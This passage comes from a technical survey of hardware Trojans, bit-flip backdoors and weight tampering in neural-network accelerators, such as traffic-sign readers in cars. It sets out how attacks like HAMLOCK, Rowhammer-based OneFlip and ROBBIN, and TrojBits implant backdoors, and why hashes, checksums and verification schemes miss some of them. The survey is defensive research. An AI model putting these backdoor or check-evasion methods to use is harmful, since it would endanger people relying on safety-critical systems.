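A proof covers one exact integer calculation, so the device has to run that same calculation, or harmless numerical differences will look like tampering. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. Sable's integer model picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions.

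Quantised accelerators are better suited to these proofs because they already calculate with integers. The proof would still have to reproduce the chip's rounding rules exactly, which may require the vendor's help.

### Secure multiparty computation and GuardianMPC

Secure multiparty computation lets two or more parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. *GuardianMPC* (Hashemi, Forte and Ganji, 2025) proposes it as a defence against backdoors, using garbled circuits.

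One party, the garbler, holds the weights. For each wire in a circuit, the garbler picks two random strings, one for 0 and one for 1, and uses them to encrypt each gate's truth table. The other party, the evaluator, receives one string per input wire. The strings for a gate's inputs decrypt exactly one row of its table, which gives the string for its output wire. The evaluator can therefore complete the calculation without learning whether any intermediate string stands for 0 or 1.

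A dishonest garbler could encrypt a different circuit from the agreed one, so GuardianMPC has the garbler prepare many copies, and the evaluator opens and inspects a random selection. With the usual settings, the chance that a wrong circuit gets through is about one in a trillion. The garbler also commits to its inputs, so it cannot change the weights afterwards. GuardianMPC also hides the network's structure by translating the network into instructions for a small general-purpose processor and garbling those.

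Hashemi and colleagues ran the evaluator on an FPGA. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network and LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, the computation that has to wait for the image took about 21 times as long as on an unprotected FPGA. Preparation takes additional time. The two parties communicated over a fast local connection with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds, which a moving car would not have. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes a large part of the overhead of such methods in general to communication between the parties.

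GuardianMPC is meant to stop a dishonest model provider, and the paper reports no test with a Trojan in the evaluator's chip. Its design should still make HAMLOCK very difficult. HAMLOCK's trigger circuit reads a sign or exponent bit, but in a garbled circuit it would read only a random string. The payload circuit could not raise a logit either, because that would require strings that the evaluator never receives. It could corrupt the calculation, but that would produce an error instead of the attacker's class.

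This protection ends where the evaluator turns strings back into ordinary numbers. Relying on the evaluator is also a risk. Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *FaultyGarble*, describe an attack that uses hardware faults against secure inference, and note that most such protocols assume the client follows the rules. A Trojan in the client's chip could break that assumption.

### Which payloads each method would catch

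Nobody appears to have tested these checks against the published joint attacks, so the table's entries are inferences from how the methods work. They assume that the checker is unaltered and that its reference values or commitment come from the genuine model file.

| What the attacker changes | Slalom's check | Proof against committed weights | GuardianMPC, with the Trojan in the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
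| Part of the network switched off (Hu-Fu) | Caught on almost every picture | No valid proof for the wrong logits | Spoils the calculation |
| Swapped weights (Warnecke and colleagues) | Caught whenever they change a layer's totals | No valid proof for the wrong logits | Spoils the calculation |
| Activations changed between layers | Caught, because the trusted part computes them | No valid proof for the wrong logits | Spoils the calculation |
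| One raised logit (HAMLOCK) | Caught on pictures with the sticker | No valid proof for the wrong logits | Spoils the calculation |
| The answer, after the last check | Missed | Missed unless someone compares the answer with the proved one | Missed |
| Nothing in the chip; the weights contain a complete backdoor | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Slalom's check would find swapped weights on ordinary pictures, as comparing logits does. If the chip adds changes δ to the weights *W*, the two sides of the test differ by

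(*x*δ)·*s*

This is almost always nonzero if the changes affect that picture. Rounding cannot hide the shift, because the test uses the totals before the chip rounds them.

Applying the test to each matrix product separately is not enough when the accelerator computes its own activations and the checker reads each layer's input from the chip. A Trojan could change an activation between two layers, and both products would still be correct for the inputs the checker was given. The checker also has to confirm that each input follows from the previous layer's output, which is the first of the three conditions for a proof.

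#### Changes outside the checked calculation

If the chip picks the class after the trusted part has checked the logits, a Trojan can change the answer at that step. The trusted part should therefore pick the class from the checked logits and send the answer directly to the brakes or display, because any chip in between could still alter it.

A similar gap exists at the input. Odetola and colleagues' Trojan replaces the input picture with one stored on the chip. Slalom's check would catch this if the trusted part had its own copy of the camera's picture, but not if a Trojan in the camera replaced the picture before either processor received it.

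A backdoor in the weights also passes these checks, as it passes a comparison of logits. Ghodsi and colleagues state in a footnote that SafetyNets cannot catch errors in the model itself. GuardianMPC, by contrast, claims to protect users of pre-trained models from backdoors. Committing to the weights stops a provider from changing them later, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that was already there. HAMLOCK's edited weights would pass for the same reason, though they do little harm if the check stops the chip from raising the logit. If the commitment is to the wrong weights, every check will confirm the wrong model, so the commitment's value depends on how the owner obtains and protects it.

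#### A Trojan in the checker

The checker needs protection because an altered one can accept any result. Slalom's check is two short calculations and a comparison for each layer, so an engineer could build it as a small separate circuit and verify it much more easily than a whole accelerator. The secret vector *s* also needs protection, because a Trojan that received a leaked *s* could choose errors that the check would miss. Researchers had already found side-channel attacks on Intel's enclaves by 2018.

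Checking a proof requires no secret, so several people can check the same proof on unrelated computers, and an attacker would have to compromise all of them. The verifier program can still contain mistakes. FlashProve comes with a fast verifier in C++ and a slow one in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The two gave the same result on every test proof, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

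## Protecting the weights and disrupting the link between model and chip

Slalom's check and the cryptographic proofs work only if the owner has the correct weights to check against. The owner also needs to confirm that the device is still using those weights. Hashes, checksums and error-correcting memory can detect tampering with a file or with memory, but a joint attack can change the weights later, inside the accelerator. Another approach is to assume that the chip may contain a Trojan and rearrange the network so that the Trojan no longer matches the model.

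### Hashes, secure boot and attestation

A weight starts in a file, moves to the device's main memory when the model loads, and then goes to a buffer inside the accelerator. A check can find only changes made before the point where it reads the weight.

The simplest check is a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called a digest, and changing a single bit of the file produces a very different digest. An owner who keeps the digest of the approved model can compare it with the digest of the file on the device.

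Secure boot runs such checks automatically at start-up. Each piece of software verifies the digital signature of the next before starting it, and the last one can verify the model file. Remote attestation lets a remote server confirm the result. The device hashes everything it loads, a protected chip signs the hashes with a secret key, and the server compares them with approved values.

If the digests include the FPGA's configuration, attestation should also detect the kind of update that Warnecke and colleagues used to load their substitute weights. It would not detect weights that enter an ASIC through a hidden connection.

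Secure boot and attestation themselves depend on trustworthy hardware. Amgain and colleagues cite Thangrycat, a 2019 flaw in the secure boot of Cisco's network equipment, which relied on an FPGA. An attacker who already controlled the device could alter the FPGA's configuration and disable the check.

### Backdoors from memory faults

Weight checks are most useful against Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. Rowhammer backdoors need no altered chip, so they are not joint attacks, but they also leave the model file unchanged.

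*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presented OneFlip, which backdoors a full-precision model by flipping a single bit. One bit can be enough because a flip in the exponent of a 32-bit number can make a weight thousands of times larger. According to the news article *Rowhammer attack can backdoor AI models with one devastating bit flip*, OneFlip averaged a 99.6% success rate and a 0.06% reduction in accuracy. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-bit attack on quantised models.

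Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBBIN* that hammering real memory also flips bits the attacker did not choose, in places that differ from one memory module to the next. They profiled three modules and found that 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of the memory pages (blocks of 4 kilobytes) had bits they could flip. In their attack, they take all these flips into account and search for a way to place the model's data on the vulnerable pages so that the flips together produce a backdoor.

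On VGG-16 at full precision, ROBBIN had a success rate above 90% and kept accuracy above 85% on all three modules. When Roy and colleagues ran OneFlip on the same modules, its success rate was 70.1% to 85.6%, and accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%. The comparison may favour ROBBIN, because Roy and colleagues hammered long enough to make the flips repeatable, and longer hammering causes more of the stray flips that OneFlip does not account for.

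ROBBIN's flips exist only in memory and disappear when the device reloads the model. An auditor who loads a copy from storage will inspect a clean model, and the file's digest will match. The device has to check the copy in memory to find the flips.

### Checking the weights in memory

Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, used Rowhammer to attack models on a graphics processor that shares its memory with the main processor, with an average success rate of 88.9%. They then had the device hash the weights in memory just before the first inference, which exposed the changes. The check took 2.42 milliseconds for a 262-kilobyte model, 111 for a 14.3-megabyte model and 206 for a 24.3-megabyte model.

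The device runs this check only once, so it would miss any bits that flip later. Repeating it for every picture would be too slow for the two larger models, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves only 33 milliseconds per picture.

#### RADAR's two-bit checksums

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed a cheaper check that runs during every inference, as the weights move from main memory to the chip's cache. It divides the 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum *M*, and calculates two bits:

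*S*_A = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2  and  *S*_B = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down. The chip compares the two bits with a stored copy.

Suppose a group contains the weights 5, −3, 20 and 7. Their sum is 29, and both bits are 0. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128, so the 5 becomes −123 and the sum becomes −99. Both bits are now 1, so the check fails. Flipping the lowest bit of the 20 would only raise the sum to 30, which leaves both bits at 0.

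Two top-bit flips in opposite directions would cancel out in a group's sum. To prevent an attacker from planning this, RADAR builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer and uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some of them before adding.

On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips and made inference 1.83% slower. CRC, a standard checksum, would have made it 9.7% slower and needed 36.4 kilobytes of storage, compared with RADAR's 5.6. When RADAR finds a corrupted group of weights, it sets them all to zero. This raised accuracy after ten flips from 0.18% to 60.7%, compared with 69.8% before the attack.

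Li, Rakin and colleagues tested RADAR only on an attack meant to ruin accuracy, and at least 91% of that attack's flips were in the top bit. A backdoor may need smaller changes, which a two-bit checksum is more likely to miss. An attacker who avoided the top bit would have to flip more bits to do the same damage. A third checksum bit would cover flips in the next bit down.

*BARE-AI* (2026) describes another runtime check, which uses the chip's built-in performance monitors instead of inspecting the weights. The check detected up to 98% of attacks on vision models.

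#### Error-correcting memory and safer placement

Error-correcting memory usually adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, describes error correction or full checksums as complete coverage, while *BARE-AI* rates error correction as ineffective against targeted flips. Both descriptions are reasonable. Error correction covers every weight, but an attacker who flips three or more bits in the same 64-bit block may get past it.

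It also takes up memory. One extra byte for every eight adds about 0.9 gigabytes to an 8-bit model with 7 billion weights. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* suggests protecting only the most sensitive 3.1% to 5.3% of the model, which forces an attacker to flip more bits elsewhere. In a physical test, changing 100 well-chosen weights reduced the robot's success at putting a block in a bowl from 14 of 20 attempts to none. After 100 random changes, it succeeded 16 times.

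A defender can also keep the weights away from vulnerable memory. Roy and colleagues did this on their second module with an 8-bit ResNet-20. Accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, and the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 62%. The sticker alone fools the unaltered model 62% of the time, so the remaining successes are not due to flipped bits. On their most vulnerable module, this defence would keep the weights out of 60.9% of the pages.

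#### Attacks on addresses and code

Even a perfect hash of the weights misses some memory faults. *Deep-TROJ* (2024) describes an attack that flips bits in the memory address of a block of weights, so the model reads a different block. A check that read the original block directly would find it intact. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that flips a bit in the program that runs the model and leaves the weights unchanged. A check therefore needs to read the weights through the same addresses the model uses, and to cover the program as well.

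### Why a swap inside the accelerator passes

The Trojan built by Warnecke and colleagues replaces weights as they move from main memory to the accelerator's buffer, so a hash of the weights in memory will be correct even while the chip calculates with the substitutes. RADAR reads the weights slightly later, but its designers assume that nobody can tamper with memory on the chip.

| Check | Where it reads the weights | Bits flipped in memory | Weights swapped in the accelerator | HAMLOCK's edited weights |
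|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash, secure boot or attestation | Storage, or memory at start-up | Missed | Missed | Found only if the approved digest comes from the clean model |
| Hash of the loaded weights | Main memory, before inference | Found if the bits flip before the check | Missed | Found only if the approved digest comes from the clean model |
| Error-correcting memory | Main memory, at each read | Found if few bits flip in the same 64 | Missed | Missed |
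| RADAR | Between main memory and the chip's cache | Top-bit flips mostly found | Missed | Might be found if the stored bits come from the clean model |

Checking the weights in the accelerator's buffer could work better. Suppose RADAR computed its sums from those weights, and the Trojan had changed 30 of them by 10 units each. A change of 10 has about a 10/128, or 8%, chance of carrying a sum past a multiple of 128. If the 30 weights were in different groups, at least one group would have about a 91% chance of failing the check, while a full hash would detect any change.

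This estimate is untested, and the check would need a circuit that the accelerator's vendor does not control. Otherwise, a dishonest vendor could send the original weights to the check and the substitutes to the arithmetic units.

Comparing digests does not detect HAMLOCK's edits if the customer downloads a model that has already been edited, because the stored digest is computed from the edited weights. The same applies to the attack in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), where a physical fault activates a backdoor already in the model. A customer who trained the model has a clean digest, but the vendor's compiler reformats the weights, so the customer would have to work out what the compiled weights should be before checking them.

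### Reordering the neurons

A Trojan aimed at particular weights or neurons works only if they are where the attacker expects them. Warnecke and colleagues suggest permuting the weights on their way to the chip, so that their Trojan cannot identify which ones to replace. They add that this would stop the attack but not detect the Trojan.

The owner can reorder a layer's neurons without changing the network's answers. Take a small network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one logit:

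*h*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂),  *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂),  *z* = 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

For the input (3, 1), the neurons output 5 and 2, and the logit is 11. The table shows what happens when the owner swaps the two neurons, or multiplies the weights going into the first neuron by a number and divides the weight coming out of it by the same number.

| Version | Output of the first neuron | Output of the second neuron | Logit |
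|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2 | 3 × 5 − 2 × 2 = 11 |
| Neurons swapped | 2 | 5 | −2 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 11 |
| First neuron scaled down by 8 | 0.625 | 2 | 24 × 0.625 − 2 × 2 = 11 |
| First neuron scaled up by 8 | 40 | 2 | 0.375 × 40 − 2 × 2 = 11 |

Suppose the input (3, 1) contains the sticker, and a Trojan acts when the first neuron's output is at least 4. The Trojan acts in the original network but not after the swap.

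For a layer of any size, let *P* be a matrix that changes the order of the neurons and *P*ᵀ the matrix that restores it. Then

*W*₂*P*ᵀ φ(*PW*₁*x* + *Pb*₁) = *W*₂ φ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

This holds because φ acts on each neuron separately. If a network later adds the outputs of two layers, as ResNet does, the neurons in those layers need to have the same order.

#### What reordering should do to each attack

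Nobody appears to have tested reordering on the published joint attacks, so the following effects are inferences from how the attacks work.

The weight-swapping Trojan finds its targets by memory address, so if the weights were reordered, it would put its substitutes in the wrong places. It replaces 16 bytes at a time, even if only one of the 16 weights needs to change. In the original order, the other 15 keep their values, but after reordering they could be wrong too. The resulting errors would probably be larger and easier to find by comparing logits.

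HAMLOCK's simplest version monitors one neuron in the first layer. That layer has 64 channels in VGG-16, so randomly shuffling them would leave the target neuron's channel in place only one time in 64. Otherwise, the circuit would monitor an ordinary neuron. If it only checks whether the neuron's output is positive, it would then trigger on many ordinary images, and a simple accuracy test would expose it.

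The owner can also reorder the logits and have trusted software restore the original order. HAMLOCK's circuit would then raise the logit of a random class. The car would still misread the stop sign, but probably not as the sign the attacker wanted.

Reordering neurons would disrupt only Hu-Fu's second design, which assigns two of every eight channels to the attack, because it would mix those channels with the others. The first design uses five of the nine positions inside each filter, and reordering neurons does not move weights within a filter.

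#### A similar idea for language models

*TrojBits* (Al Ghanim, Santriaji and colleagues, 2023) suggests a similar defense against Rowhammer attacks on language models. Its attack flips bits in the embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word) of a rare word such as "cf", which then acts as the trigger. If the defender scrambles the table of embeddings, the flips change a different word's embedding, and the attacker may never find out which word it was. An ordinary user could still trigger the attack by typing that word by accident.

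They say this defence needs more investigation and give no figures for it. They do give figures for another defence, which replaces the embeddings of rare words with those of words typical of the class that needs protection. It cut the attack's success rate from 94.03% to 24.25% on a news-sorting task, but only from about 95% to about 61% on two other tasks.

#### Keeping the order secret

A fixed order protects the owner only until the attacker learns it. An attacker who extracts the reordered model from a device can calculate new substitute weights for it. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* makes the same point about shuffling weights in memory, and adds that repeatedly moving gigabytes of weights takes a lot of bandwidth. Bandwidth should matter less for a small network. The last layer of the traffic-sign reader has about 44,000 weights, so the car could choose a new order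 for that layer's inputs each time it starts.

### Rescaling the neurons

The last two rows of the table show how scaling changes the signal without changing the logit. This works because ReLU(*ca*) = *c*·ReLU(*a*) for any positive number *c*. Scaling down by a factor of 8 reduces the sticker's output to 0.625, which is too low to activate a Trojan with a threshold of 4.

The owner could also test for a Trojan by scaling neurons up. An ordinary input such as (1, 1) gives the first neuron an output of 1, which is too low to trigger the Trojan. If the owner scales the neuron up by a factor of 8, the same input gives an output of 8, which triggers it.

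In a ReLU network, the owner can scale every hidden neuron at once instead of guessing which one to scale. To do this, the owner multiplies the first layer's weights and every hidden layer's biases by 1,024 and divides the last layer's weights by 1,024. All the hidden activations become 1,024 times larger, while the logits stay the same. In floating-point arithmetic, multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so a clean chip should give exactly the same logits as before unless a number gets too large or too small for the format.

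The three-neuron version of HAMLOCK compares exponents with thresholds, and in this test it should act on any ordinary picture that activates all three neurons strongly enough. The attacker could choose a much higher threshold, but the sticker would then have to produce a much stronger signal in normal use.

Rescaling does not defeat a circuit that reads only the sign, because positive numbers stay positive and a neuron that outputs zero on ordinary pictures still outputs zero. The owner would have to rely on reordering to defeat that circuit.

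Rescaling also does little on an 8-bit accelerator such as the DPU. If every activation in a layer becomes 1,024 times larger, quantisation makes the rounding steps 1,024 times larger too, so the integers on the chip stay the same. Scaling one neuron differently from the rest would change its integers but reduce precision somewhat. No one has published test results for either use of rescaling against a joint attack.

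### How the vendor can realign the two parts

Amgain and colleagues argue that HAMLOCK can still work when the way the model is mapped onto the chip changes, because a vendor that controls the compiler can assign the edited neurons to the altered units. If the neurons and units still do not match, the attacker can automatically generate a new version of the model that fits the chip.

Their argument concerns accidental changes, such as different compiler settings, but it also applies to deliberate reordering. If the owner reorders the neurons and then gives the model to the vendor's compiler, the compiler can recognise the edited neuron by its weights. If the vendor edits the model after receiving it, the earlier reordering makes no difference.

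The owner would therefore have to reorder the weights after compilation, on a processor the vendor does not control. This is difficult when the compiled file has a secret format. Warnecke and colleagues found that the DPU vendor's own tools could not read the weights in a compiled file, so they located the weights by compiling their own models and comparing the resulting files. With an open compiler, the owner would not have to search for the weights this way.

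#### Using separate suppliers

These problems are a good reason to get the chip, the compiler and the model from companies that do not work together. A chip vendor could still add HAMLOCK's circuit, but it would no longer decide where each neuron runs, and it could not edit the model unnoticed if the owner compiled the model elsewhere. Hu-Fu's attacker also needs to supply both the accelerator and the software that prepares the model.

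Separation helps less against the weight-swapping Trojan, because the people who build the circuit and those who load the weights need not know each other. It also fails if two suppliers secretly cooperate. An outside compiler is not always an option either, since two of the chips Shin tested worked properly only with their own vendor's quantisation.

An owner could split the manufacture of one chip between two foundries so that neither sees the complete circuit. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* predicts that this would hide very little, because a neural network repeats the same few operations, so a foundry could guess the missing parts. Warnecke and colleagues consider protecting the design itself, either by strictly controlling files, staff and tools or by publishing the whole design so that anyone can inspect it. With either approach, the owner still needs a foundry they can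 trust.

### Making the Trojan larger

In 2018, Clements and Lao proposed combining hardware testing with adversarial training, in which the designer adds slightly altered images with correct labels to the training data before production. This should make the network harder to mislead, so a Trojan would have to alter more neurons to change the network's answer. The larger change might be visible in a side channel, such as power use, when the Trojan acts.

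They did not test this, but their experiments show that the network's design affects the size of the Trojan. In one set of tests on handwritten digits, the attacker had to alter five neurons in the fifth layer (0.09%) when the network used ReLU, which has no upper limit. With tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1, that rose to about 89 neurons (1.51%). In the other hidden layers, tanh roughly tripled the number.

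The proposal has two weaknesses even against the attack it was meant for. The extra power use appears only when the Trojan acts, and a tester without the attacker's image will probably never see it. The attacker can also choose a layer where a few changes are enough.

Making the model more robust would not help against HAMLOCK, because its circuit raises a logit after the last layer has finished. Against the weight-swapping Trojan, a more robust model might force the attacker to replace more weights or use a larger sticker. However, Warnecke and colleagues tried up to 100 replaced weights and report a hardware overhead below 1%, so even a Trojan three times as large as their 30-weight version would be hard to notice.

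## Why these attacks are hard to catch in deployed safety-critical systems

Many of the defences described so far need design files, a trusted processor with spare processing time, or a chip that a laboratory can destroy. A carmaker often has none of these, and a crash investigator may have even less to work with.

### From purchase to accident investigation

Suppose a carmaker buys a camera unit that contains the traffic-sign reader described earlier. The unit's supplier probably bought the chip from another company, which may have licensed the accelerator from a third. The carmaker can test the finished unit, but the circuit files stay with the companies further up the supply chain.

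Opening a returned unit helps only a little. If its accelerator reads the weights from shared memory, as the DPU does, an engineer could copy them from there. Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to verify the weights on a returned device, because the device loads them while it runs or left the factory with them, but this is too pessimistic for such accelerators. However, the copy would not reveal Warnecke and colleagues' Trojan, which swaps the weights inside the chip.

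Encryption usually prevents an FPGA's owner from reading its configuration, but it does not reliably keep attackers out. Warnecke and colleagues note that these protections are hard to implement and apply correctly. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, reports extracting the encryption key of a "military grade" FPGA in 0.01 seconds with about $100 of equipment.

In a car on the road, any check for an attack has to run as fast as the camera produces frames. The car's sealed computing unit has limited power and cooling, which makes it hard to add a second processor later.

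Updates can deliver an attack and also destroy evidence of it. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the Trojan in every car but load the substitute weights only into chosen ones. An investigator who tested another car of the same make and model would see only correct answers. If the carmaker updates all its cars after a crash, the investigator would also need an archived copy of the old neural network to repeat the test.

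If one of these cars drives through a stop sign, the sticker may be gone by the time anyone examines the sign. The camera unit may have saved the answer "speed limit" but not the picture. Anything the chip kept in ordinary working memory, such as a count of its predictions, disappears when the power fails.

A wrong answer alone would not look suspicious, because the sign reader misread about one test picture in 18 even without a Trojan. An investigator would have good reason to blame the model or a temporary hardware fault. Amgain and colleagues argue that investigators would have to disprove a plausible system failure, which is much harder than finding a clear sign of tampering.

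A long delay may be harder to build than the proposal for a mileage trigger suggests. The proposed trigger uses an ordinary counter, which restarts at zero whenever the car switches off. At 30 pictures a second, it would reach only 216,000 in a two-hour drive. To wait for months, the Trojan would need memory that keeps its contents without power, or a date or mileage reading from elsewhere in the car, and either would give an inspector more to find.

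### What functional-safety rules assume

Functional safety is the part of engineering that deals with dangerous malfunctions. The main standard for cars, ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018), covers two kinds of failure, random hardware and systematic.

Engineers can estimate the probability of a random failure, such as a worn-out transistor. The standard's strictest limit, for the most safety-critical functions, is 10 failures per billion hours of operation (Texas Instruments, 2020). If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, that allows four such failures a year across all of them.

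*What is the difference between Random Hardware Failure and Systematic Failure?* (The GSEG, 2022) quotes the standard's definition of a systematic failure as one that has a definite cause and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove. A Trojan fits this definition well. However, Rajaram (2020) explains that chip manufacturers deal with systematic failures through rigorous development processes and leave them out of the failure-rate calculation. A chip with a Trojan could therefore meet the limit of 10 failures per billion hours. The development process would catch the Trojan only if someone honest checked the right part of the design, and the attacker may be in charge of those checks.

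Safety engineers also rely on independence. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes a dual-point failure as one that results from two independent faults. If *H* is a fault in the chip and *M* a fault in the model, the probability of having both is

*P*(*H* and *M*) = *P*(*H*) × *P*(*M* given *H*)

If the faults are independent, the last term is *P*(*M*). If each fault affects one car in 100,000, both then occur in one car in 10 billion. But if a single vendor alters the chip and edits the model to match, *P*(*M* given *H*) is close to 1, and both occur in about one car in 100,000.

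ISO 26262 recognises that faults can have a shared cause. One of its examples is a pair of lockstep processors that fail in exactly the same way, as they would if both contained the same Trojan. The 2018 edition added guidance on dependent failures and references to cybersecurity, so a safety engineer could include sabotage in an analysis of dependent failures.

A newer ISO document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. A trade-press article, Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, says it also addresses cybersecurity, but the official summary does not mention attackers. A draft that ISO circulated in August 2024 has one chapter on measures during operation, including collecting data from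 cars in use, and another on how far developers can trust their AI software tools. Both could help against a joint attack if a manufacturer applied them with sabotage in mind. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision.

### What cybersecurity rules add

Cybersecurity rules do consider attackers. The most important one for cars is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which a new vehicle type must meet for approval in the countries that apply it. The manufacturer must assess a list of threats, and threat 27.1 is hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". This covers every joint attack in which someone alters the chip before the car leaves the factory.

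The required response is much vaguer. For deliberately altered parts (threat 27.1), the regulation requires manufacturers to follow "cybersecurity best practices for software and hardware development". For software bugs, the next threat on the list, it also requires testing "with adequate coverage", but it does not require this for altered parts.

Carmakers are responsible for their supply chains. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, so they have to identify the risks their suppliers pose and pass security requirements on to those suppliers, for example through contracts. A contract can give the carmaker access to design files, but a dishonest supplier can sign the contract and still hand over false files.

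Many manufacturers organise this work with ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne, recommends using the standard for risk management, supplier management, monitoring and incident response. Whether these processes lead to a test that could expose a joint attack depends on the risks the manufacturer identifies.

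The approval authority tests a sample vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer has implemented its documented security measures, and concentrates on the risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rated high. A manufacturer that rated a chip Trojan as very unlikely could therefore pass without anyone testing for one.

| Rule | What it requires | Could it expose a joint attack? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, limits on random failures | A low rate of random hardware failures | No, because the calculation leaves out systematic failures |
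| Regulation 155, threat 27.1 | Best practices against deliberately altered parts | Only if the manufacturer chooses a suitable test |
| Regulation 155, paragraph 7.3.2 | Management of supplier-related risks | Only if the supplier provides honest design files or allows independent testing |
| Regulation 155, paragraphs 5.1.2 and 7.3.6 | Tests of the security measures in place | Only if those measures include checking the chip's answers |
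| Regulation 155, paragraph 7.3.7 | Detection of attacks, and data for analysing them afterwards | Yes, if the car saves the right data |

None of these clauses requires a comparison with a trusted copy of the model, an inspection of the finished chip or any other specific check that could expose a joint attack. The strongest basis for demanding such a check is paragraph 7.3.4 of Regulation 155, which says that if a listed measure is not sufficient for a risk, the manufacturer must add another appropriate one. An approval authority could argue that best practices alone are not sufficient for a chip from an untrusted supplier, but it would first have to persuade the manufacturer that the risk is real.

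Rules for medical devices have a similar gap. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of internet-connected devices to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The list could help a hospital find a device with a vulnerable software library, but it would not show an extra circuit in the accelerator that analyses the device's scans.

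### What real cases show

Amgain and colleagues support their threat model with two real cases. Both show that serious hardware weaknesses can go unnoticed, but neither is clear evidence that anyone planted a Trojan.

#### The Actel FPGA

In May 2012, a draft paper by Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs became public by accident. It described a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a "military grade" FPGA from Actel, which by then belonged to Microsemi. The final version, *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, places the backdoor among extra functions of the JTAG interface, which engineers use to test and program chips.

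An attacker with a secret key could read the chip's configuration or reprogram it. Skorobogatov and Woods extracted the key in one day and found that four families of chips shared it, according to their statement in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012). *Silicon scanning reveals hidden*, their summary of the work, describes this as the first documented backdoor in a real-world chip, as far as they knew.

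Microsemi disputed this, telling SecurityWeek that "no designed feature" would let anyone get around the user's security and that it could not confirm or deny the findings without more technical details. It also said that it disabled the chip's internal test facility before shipping, and that only the customer's own passcode could open it. The researchers replied that they could extract the passcode too.

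Schneier also quotes a sceptical researcher who thought the function was probably a leftover debugging feature, perhaps part of a JTAG design that Actel had bought from another company. The researcher thought a foundry was very unlikely to have added such a complex function, but could easily flip a bit to re-enable a disabled one.

Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had confirmed the backdoor was the factory test interface. The researchers also denied ever claiming that a Chinese manufacturer put it there. The access was therefore real, but the evidence does not show malicious intent. The case is still a warning for accident investigators, because Microsemi and the researchers at first disagreed about what the function was, even after the researchers had found it and extracted its key. Only a new chip design could remove the function completely.

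HAMLOCK needs only a few comparators and gates, so the sceptic's point about complexity applies less to it. A foundry would still have to find the right wires in the layout, which is much easier for the company that designed the accelerator.

#### Cisco's secure boot

The second case is Thrangrycat, a secure-boot flaw that let an attacker who already controlled a Cisco device alter its FPGA. CERT Coordination Center's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) traces the flaw to a faulty check on the code that manages the FPGA. An attacker who combined it with another flaw in Cisco's software could bypass secure boot remotely and block later updates to the security module.

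This was a design mistake, and the note reports no attack that used it. The mistake shows how someone could change an FPGA after delivery, as Warnecke and colleagues' attacker does, and then prevent the owner from repairing it.

### How plausible the threat is

Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that incidents involving deep learning accelerators have not been widely observed. No government or manufacturer appears to have announced finding one since.

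The absence of reported attacks is only weak evidence of safety. If *d* is the probability that someone would have found and reported an attack if one existed, the lack of reports multiplies the odds that an attack exists by 1 − *d*. When *d* is 10%, the odds fall by only 10%. But the difficulty of detection is not evidence that attacks have happened, so any estimate has to depend mainly on what attackers can do and why they would choose this method.

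#### The case that it demands too much

Warnecke and colleagues' attack needs access to the accelerator before or during manufacture and then access to a particular car, perhaps years later. Even with that access, it worked on only about 78% of pictures with the sticker.

A person with that much access to the car probably has easier options. Regulation 155's list of threats includes false messages on the car's internal network, malicious updates and attacks through the diagnostic port. An attacker who only wants to cause a crash could use one of these without altering a chip.

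A HAMLOCK attacker needs no access to the car after delivery, but has to know the model, edit it and match it to the Trojan circuit. Someone must also put the sticker where the camera will see it at the right moment. A large chip company would risk its whole business, since the Trojan would be in many chips and a single discovery could expose it.

#### The reply about states and large suppliers

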